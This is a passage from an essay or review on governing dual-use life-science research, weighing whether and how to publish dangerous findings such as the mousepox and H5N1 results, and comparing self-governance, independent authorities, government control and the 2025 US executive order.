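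Whether precaution favours publishing therefore depends on who would use the details and what for. With the botulinum toxin, Lewis and colleagues think the worst case was a new weapon of terror rather than a global catastrophe, so the benefit of a faster check may have justified at least limited disclosure. They would demand much stronger reasons for disclosing the mousepox result, because vaccine-resistant smallpox could threaten civilisation. The argument from defences is also more relevant to which laboratories should have the details than to whether everyone should. If a vetted group could develop the vaccine, publishing the details to everyone might add little except risk.

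### Relman and Bennett reply

In *The Increasingly Compelling Moral Responsibilities of Life Scientists* (2013), Relman argues that the bird flu research would bring only modest benefits, that its risks were potentially grave, and that the means of reducing them were inadequate. This argument doesn't require an exact probability. If publication in the example above would save 5 lives instead of 100, it would do more harm than good once the added risk passed 1 in 2 million, so someone could be very unsure of the risk and still oppose publishing. But the argument depends on the benefits being small, and most of the board came to disagree about that. Relman also thinks that scientists should consider much earlier whether to do such work at all.

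Bennett makes the more basic objection that no one can calculate the odds of an event that has never happened, such as the release of engineered H5N1. For Bennett, the challenge is to develop "alternative modes of reasoning about future dangers and future goods". Bennett wanted a mechanism for redacted publication, so one can doubt such calculations without favouring either a ban or full disclosure.

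In *H5N1 and the Politics of Truth* (2013), Bennett adds that the possible harms and benefits depend as much on how scientists conduct and discuss the work as on the biology. This has some historical support, since American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start its own programme, according to Lewis and colleagues. A risk is especially hard to estimate when discussing it can change its probability.

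Still, we can reason about how likely an event is, even if it has never happened, by considering what it would require. Miller and Selgelid suggest looking at terrorists' ability, opportunity and motivation, and at how the authorities could respond. They also warn against overconfidence, since arguably nobody could have predicted that research on controlling mice would point towards vaccine-resistant smallpox, though other researchers at the same institution thought the mousepox result was predictable. Bennett is right that the resulting figure would not resemble an insurer's estimate of house fires. But an editor has to decide about the manuscript, and any alternative way of reasoning will also need to distinguish likely dangers from remote ones.

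### Is withholding futile?

All of this assumes that withholding would reduce the risk. Many scientists doubt it, either because the information is already public or because someone else will soon discover it.

Ramshaw makes the first claim. Miller and Selgelid reply that assembled facts are more dangerous than scattered ones, and this applies to single papers too. A paper that combines familiar methods may save a malicious reader years of work even if no single line is new. Its danger depends on how much it adds to what people can easily find. Lewis and colleagues compare a weapon to a puzzle, in which the most dangerous piece to publish is the one that would be hardest to discover.

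It also matters who the likely misusers are. A few highly skilled groups could probably discover an easy result for themselves, so publishing it gives them little and may help defenders. For a large number of unskilled people, having to discover even an easy result may be a real obstacle. Participants at the Geneva meeting said that knowledgeable scientists could work out the missing parts of the bird flu papers, which suggests that redaction would not stop a government laboratory but doesn't show that it would fail to stop anyone else. Late attempts at secrecy can backfire, though, because a public argument about a paper shows malicious readers which findings experts fear most.

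The second claim is that if one scientist keeps quiet, another will publish the same thing shortly afterwards. Douglas has three replies:

- Individuals can cause useful delays. Any of the scientists who paused their bird flu experiments in 2012 could have broken the agreement, and it held for about a year. A delay of months or years may be long enough to develop new regulations or defences.
- Small delays may add up, because later discoveries build on earlier ones.
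- Even someone whose choice makes no difference may have a reason not to join a group that together does wrong. Many people think this about their own carbon emissions.

The pause on experiments is good evidence that a small field can restrain itself, but an agreement not to publish finished work might be harder to keep. The point about accumulating delays applies to vaccines as much as to weapons. The carbon comparison holds only if the group is acting wrongly, which it isn't if publishing is justified.

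How much a delay achieves depends partly on how directly someone could use the finding. The NSABB's definition of dual-use research of concern covers only knowledge, products or technologies that could be "directly misapplied" by others. The mousepox result was some way from this, since a malicious reader would still have had to obtain smallpox and test whether the result held for it. The board split over how soon anyone could misuse Fouchier's data. Withholding a directly usable finding forces a malicious person to do the research, but withholding one that needs much further work denies them only one step, and the other steps already offer some protection, including the need for practical laboratory skill that papers seldom convey.

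Lewis and colleagues advise considering future hazards as well as present ones, because a finding that is harmless today may become dangerous when the techniques needed to exploit it get cheaper. Editors can't take back a paper once it is published, so withholding it leaves them the choice of publishing it later.

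## Who should decide, and at what stage?

At present, authors and editors mostly decide what to publish, and the law doesn't compel them. In 2004 the US National Research Council recommended keeping this system, which is called self-governance. Selgelid gives three reasons for doubting that self-governance is wise.

Scientists seldom have any training in security, and sometimes they can't get the facts they need. The danger of the mousepox paper depended on how likely terrorists were to obtain smallpox, perhaps from old Soviet weapons stocks. Any detailed information about that is classified, so a virologist could judge whether the mousepox result was likely to hold for smallpox, but not how likely terrorists were to get the virus.

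Scientists also have a career interest in publishing, and their work makes them likely to favour science when it conflicts with security. A classified briefing, like the one the NSABB received in 2012, could give them some of the facts they lack, but it wouldn't change their interests or priorities.

Donald Kennedy, as editor of *Science*, would have published the 1918 influenza paper whatever the NSABB, the expert board the government had appointed to assess such risks, said about it. Imperiale and Casadevall report that editors who receive gain-of-function papers have almost always published them in full, usually after asking for more detail about safety. That could be bias, but it could also mean that most of the papers deserved publication.

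### Would officials do better?

Selgelid makes much the same complaints about government control. Bureaucrats and security experts are likely to favour security because of their jobs, and they may not know enough to judge a paper's scientific importance. Government control would also reduce academic freedom and might hinder scientific progress. Selgelid also worries that it could be one more loss of liberty in the name of the "war on terrorism", with effects on free speech well beyond biology.

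*Reconciling Regulation with Scientific Autonomy in Dual-use Research* (Evans, Selgelid and Simpson, 2022) explains why even a well-meaning regulator would tend to withhold too much. If a regulator allows a paper that later helps someone cause an epidemic, the public will blame the regulator. If the paper instead leads to a vaccine twenty years later, nobody will remember who allowed it. Regulators therefore have an incentive to overestimate harms and underestimate benefits. Some officials also have worse motives. In 2003, officials at the US Environmental Protection Agency tried to suppress data on climate change.

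Governments' power to classify research varies by country. According to Miller and Selgelid, the American government can classify only research that it has funded, apart from nuclear discoveries and information in patent applications. The Australian government can also classify research that it did not fund.

### Five ways to divide the decision

Miller and Selgelid compare five systems, from the least restrictive to the most. Each is a package that also covers who may approve experiments, whether laboratories need licences, and what training and background checks their staff must have. For publication of university research, they work as follows:

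| System | Who decides whether to publish | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Individual autonomy | Author and editor | Reject |
| Institutional control | Author and editor | Reject |
| Institutional and governmental control | Author and editor | Acceptable |
| Independent authority | A body of scientists, security experts and ethicists | Acceptable |
| Governmental control | Government | Reject |

Under **individual autonomy**, scientists and editors decide everything, including laboratory safety. Miller and Selgelid think the history of research on human subjects, such as the Tuskegee syphilis study, shows that we can't always trust scientists to govern themselves. They also argue that a government that allowed this would be neglecting its duty to protect its citizens from threats such as an artificial pandemic.

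Under **institutional control**, the government regulates physical safety, and a committee at each university decides which experiments may go ahead. Miller and Selgelid reject this option because it would not require licences, background checks or training. **Institutional and governmental control** would require all three and preserve about as much academic freedom, so they see no reason to prefer institutional control alone.

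**Governmental control** gives the decision to those with the most security expertise and the most responsibility for national security. But Miller and Selgelid expect governments to overvalue security and keep extending their own powers. A government might also want dangerous research to continue in secret, which could make others suspect a weapons programme.

An **independent authority** would have the final say on both experiments and publication, and the government could not ordinarily overrule it. University committees would handle most cases and refer the hard ones to the authority. Some members would have security clearance, and no author or editor would judge their own work. The main drawback is that the authority would rule on publication only after the research was finished. Scientists would risk spending years on work they could never publish, so they would avoid the fields where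 a ban was most likely, including some that matter for health and defence.

Miller and Selgelid find no decisive reason to choose between an independent authority and institutional and governmental control. Both seem workable, and much depends on details that nobody had yet worked out. Some of the authority's advantages are available without it, since the government could give security advice to university committees.

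I think this understates the difference. Those committees would rule on experiments, but authors and editors would still decide what to publish. Miller and Selgelid admit that, even after compulsory training, scientists would lack classified information and still face pressure to publish. So anyone convinced by Selgelid's objections to self-governance has a reason to prefer the independent authority, at least for publication. Policymakers could also split the packages, leaving most experiments to the universities and sending only the most worrying manuscripts to the authority.

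Evans and colleagues want the body that makes these decisions to be independent of politicians facing election and of any agency with a stake in the outcome. The NSABB lacks this independence because the National Institutes of Health (NIH), a major funder of gain-of-function research, coordinates the board and can shape its membership. In 2014, the NIH dismissed the board's original members just as worries about laboratory safety were growing.

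They also borrow a test from American free-speech law, under which the most intrusive restrictions must serve a compelling interest, be narrowly tailored to it, and be the least restrictive means available. If redaction would be enough, the authority could not suppress the whole paper. The authority would still have to decide whether redaction would be enough, which people disagreed about in 2012.

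Finally, they limit what can count as a danger, using an argument that the philosopher Thomas Scanlon made in 1972. People who regard themselves as free and equal could reasonably accept a ban on bomb-making instructions but not on arguments for revolution, because the government would then be deciding what they may hear and believe. An authority could likewise withhold technical details that would help someone start a pandemic, but not climate data that embarrassed a minister. A clear limit would also reassure scientists in other fields, who might otherwise avoid any topic that a regulator could dislike.

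### Can scientists regulate themselves?

In *Can Scientists Regulate the Publication of Dual Use Research?*, Resnik (2010) answers yes, provided that scientists commit to effective policies and a culture of shared responsibility. In a later chapter in the Rappert and Selgelid collection, Resnik accepts that objections like Selgelid's have some merit, and adds that scientists have no legal power to classify information. But government restrictions can obstruct collaboration and publication, and give politicians a way to interfere.

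Resnik also describes precautions that scientists can take where the law doesn't require any. When the 1918 influenza paper came out, the virus was not yet on the American list of dangerous agents. Scientists can check who is requesting a sample even when the material isn't on a list.

This works only if scientists notice the danger. Resnik cites a survey in which most American life scientists were aware of biosecurity issues, though a majority thought the risk of an attack was small. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* (2014) reports that, in many studies, relatively few practising scientists were aware of their work's destructive potential. Both findings could be right, because someone can know about bioterrorism in general without connecting it to their own experiments.

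Selgelid objects that scientists have reasons not to commit themselves to self-regulation, which is the condition Resnik sets. Self-regulation seems most promising where scientists lose little by being cautious. Turning away a suspicious request for a virus takes some time, but a scientist who gives up a paper in *Science* might miss a promotion.

In *Biodefence and the production of knowledge* (2013), Allen Buchanan and Maureen Kelley argue that the debate is distorted because people usually ask only how to keep science open while preventing others from misusing it. They would design institutions to do as well as possible on several values at once: producing knowledge, protecting human and animal subjects, promoting public health at home and abroad, preserving freedom of inquiry, and constraining government power.

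The last of these five values, limiting government power, makes the most difference here. If the only danger comes from terrorists, giving the government more control seems to have no downside except some lost science. If limiting government power matters in itself, the extra control is a drawback even when officials never misuse it. But two people could accept all five values and still disagree about whether to create an independent authority, because they could weigh the values differently.

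### What would be left for scientists to do?

If a good regulator existed, scientists might say that preventing misuse was the regulator's responsibility. Douglas considers this the most promising defence of scientific isolationism, the view that decisions in science may ignore how others will use the results. The defence relies on a division of moral labour, in which people take on different responsibilities because this achieves moral goals more efficiently. A lawyer argues for one client and leaves it to the legal system to produce just verdicts. A shopkeeper may cut prices without worrying about the harm to a rival, because the government regulates the market for the common good.

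Dividing the work in science could be efficient for similar reasons. Scientists and regulators wouldn't both have to assess the same project, the assessors could combine scientific, security and ethical expertise, and they could assess whole types of research at once.

Douglas raises two difficulties. The arrangement excuses scientists only if the regulators do their part, and often they don't. Committees that review research on human subjects do not usually consider whether someone could misuse the results, and neither do most funders, though some British funders have asked applicants about it since 2005. And even if the regulators did everything they should, it would be safer for scientists to make at least a brief assessment when there is a clear and severe risk. Such cases are rare, so this would take little effort, and it might prevent a disaster.

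The defence therefore fails for dual-use problems, which normally arise only when the risk is clear and severe, though it may excuse scientists from thinking about misuse in most of their work. Scientists should also keep the duty to consider misuse because they are the first to know what their experiments found, and a regulator can't assess an unexpected result until someone reports it.

### Making redaction workable

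Whoever decides, redaction will remain unattractive if qualified laboratories can't get the missing details. In a 2016 report that Evans and colleagues quote, the NSABB noted that attempts had still not produced a system for sharing unclassified details only with those who need them.

Timing is part of the difficulty. *One Study, Two Paths* explains that it is almost impossible to control the spread of a manuscript once it exists, and that editors may be unable to assess the risk when it arrives. A funder that identified a project as risky at the start could agree with the scientists on what to leave out of the paper, and alert the journal before any drafts circulated.

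Miller and Selgelid would share the details left out of a paper with people who have security clearance, as far as necessary to check the result. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity Governance for the Real World* (2016) describes a National Academies committee that was considering how to store sensitive findings. Evans and colleagues point out that a project can already be moved to an agency that can classify it, for example from the health department to the defence department.

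But critics say nuclear secrecy held back civilian nuclear power, because only people working on national security and firms large enough to get clearances could see the information. For bird flu, a system based on American clearances would also exclude many foreign laboratories, including some in countries where the virus is spreading and the details would be most useful.

Redaction does not always remove the danger. Miller and Selgelid note that the danger sometimes lies in the general idea of a discovery, so even a published summary would reveal too much.

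### From papers to experiments

These problems are a reason to intervene sooner. The American policy of March 2012 required agencies to review both proposed and current projects involving any of 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins. If a review raised concerns, the researchers had to write a plan to reduce the risk. Ken Berns, a member of the NSABB, was pleased because the board had recommended this six years earlier. Ruth Faden and Ruth Karron of Johns Hopkins University went further and called for an international body to review such work in advance, according to Relias Media's *Researchers weigh in on H5N1 research*.

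Another reason is that withholding a paper does not stop a virus from accidentally escaping from the laboratory that made it. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated that a laboratory doing this kind of work had between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic each year. Fouchier used the same data but allowed for the special precautions at Erasmus, and calculated one pandemic every 33 billion years. Selgelid reports both figures in the 2016 paper on gain-of-function research and points out that other laboratories may do similar work less safely, even if Fouchier is right about Erasmus.

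The NIH commissioned Selgelid's paper after the government paused funding for certain experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS in 2014. It proposes eight principles, of which these bear most directly on who should decide, and when:

- **Proportionality:** how far we can reasonably expect the research to answer the public health question, and to bring benefits that outweigh the risks.
- **Minimisation of risks:** how confident we are that no safer research would be equally beneficial, and whether the scientists have taken reasonable precautions.
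- **Good governance:** decisions should reflect, as far as possible, the values of citizens and the risks they are willing to take.
- **International engagement:** other countries should have a say, because a pandemic would affect them too.

Selgelid holds that a study can do better or worse on each of these criteria, which places it somewhere between clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable. Failing one criterion does not by itself rule a study out.

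The question about safer alternatives is most useful before the experiment, because once a dangerous virus exists, an editor can't choose a safer way of studying it. The principle of good governance also counts against any system that leaves the decision to experts alone. Even perfect figures for risks and benefits wouldn't show how much risk is worth taking for knowledge, and scientists have no special authority on that. Relman, whom Selgelid quotes, calls it unethical to put so many people at risk and then consult only scientists.

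Deciding early also weakens Miller and Selgelid's objection to an independent authority, because scientists would learn of a refusal before doing years of work. But reviewers know less at that stage, and a committee might well have approved the mousepox project. Early review can reduce the number of dangerous manuscripts, but someone will still have to decide whether to publish dangerous results that nobody expected.

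### The American rules of 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*. It ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries of concern, such as China, and in other countries without adequate oversight. It also suspended such federally funded research in the United States until a new policy was ready. Institutions must report this research, and those that break the rules can lose federal life-science grants for up to five years. The government is to make information about the research public, except where that would compromise national security or intellectual property.

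The order gave officials 120 days to write the new policy, but the funding ban that 虎嗅网 describes did not appear until July 2026.

The order contains no rule about what scientists may publish, and a funding ban gives editors no guidance on papers about research paid for by a company or another government. The order did call for a strategy on research without federal funding, including proposals for new laws where the government lacks the power to act. A ban on whole categories of work is also less flexible than Selgelid's principles, under which an unusually important and well-contained study could be more acceptable than a trivial one. If the work moves to countries with weaker oversight, the risk of an accident could rise.

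In a commentary responding to the order, Resnik notes that transparency is one of the order's pillars, and that many commentators and government leaders think earlier policies did not go far enough. Resnik wants journals to be equally transparent when they review dual-use research of concern. This would make it easier to test Selgelid's suspicion that scientists favour science over security, since outsiders can't judge editors' decisions without knowing which papers the editors worried about and why they published them anyway.
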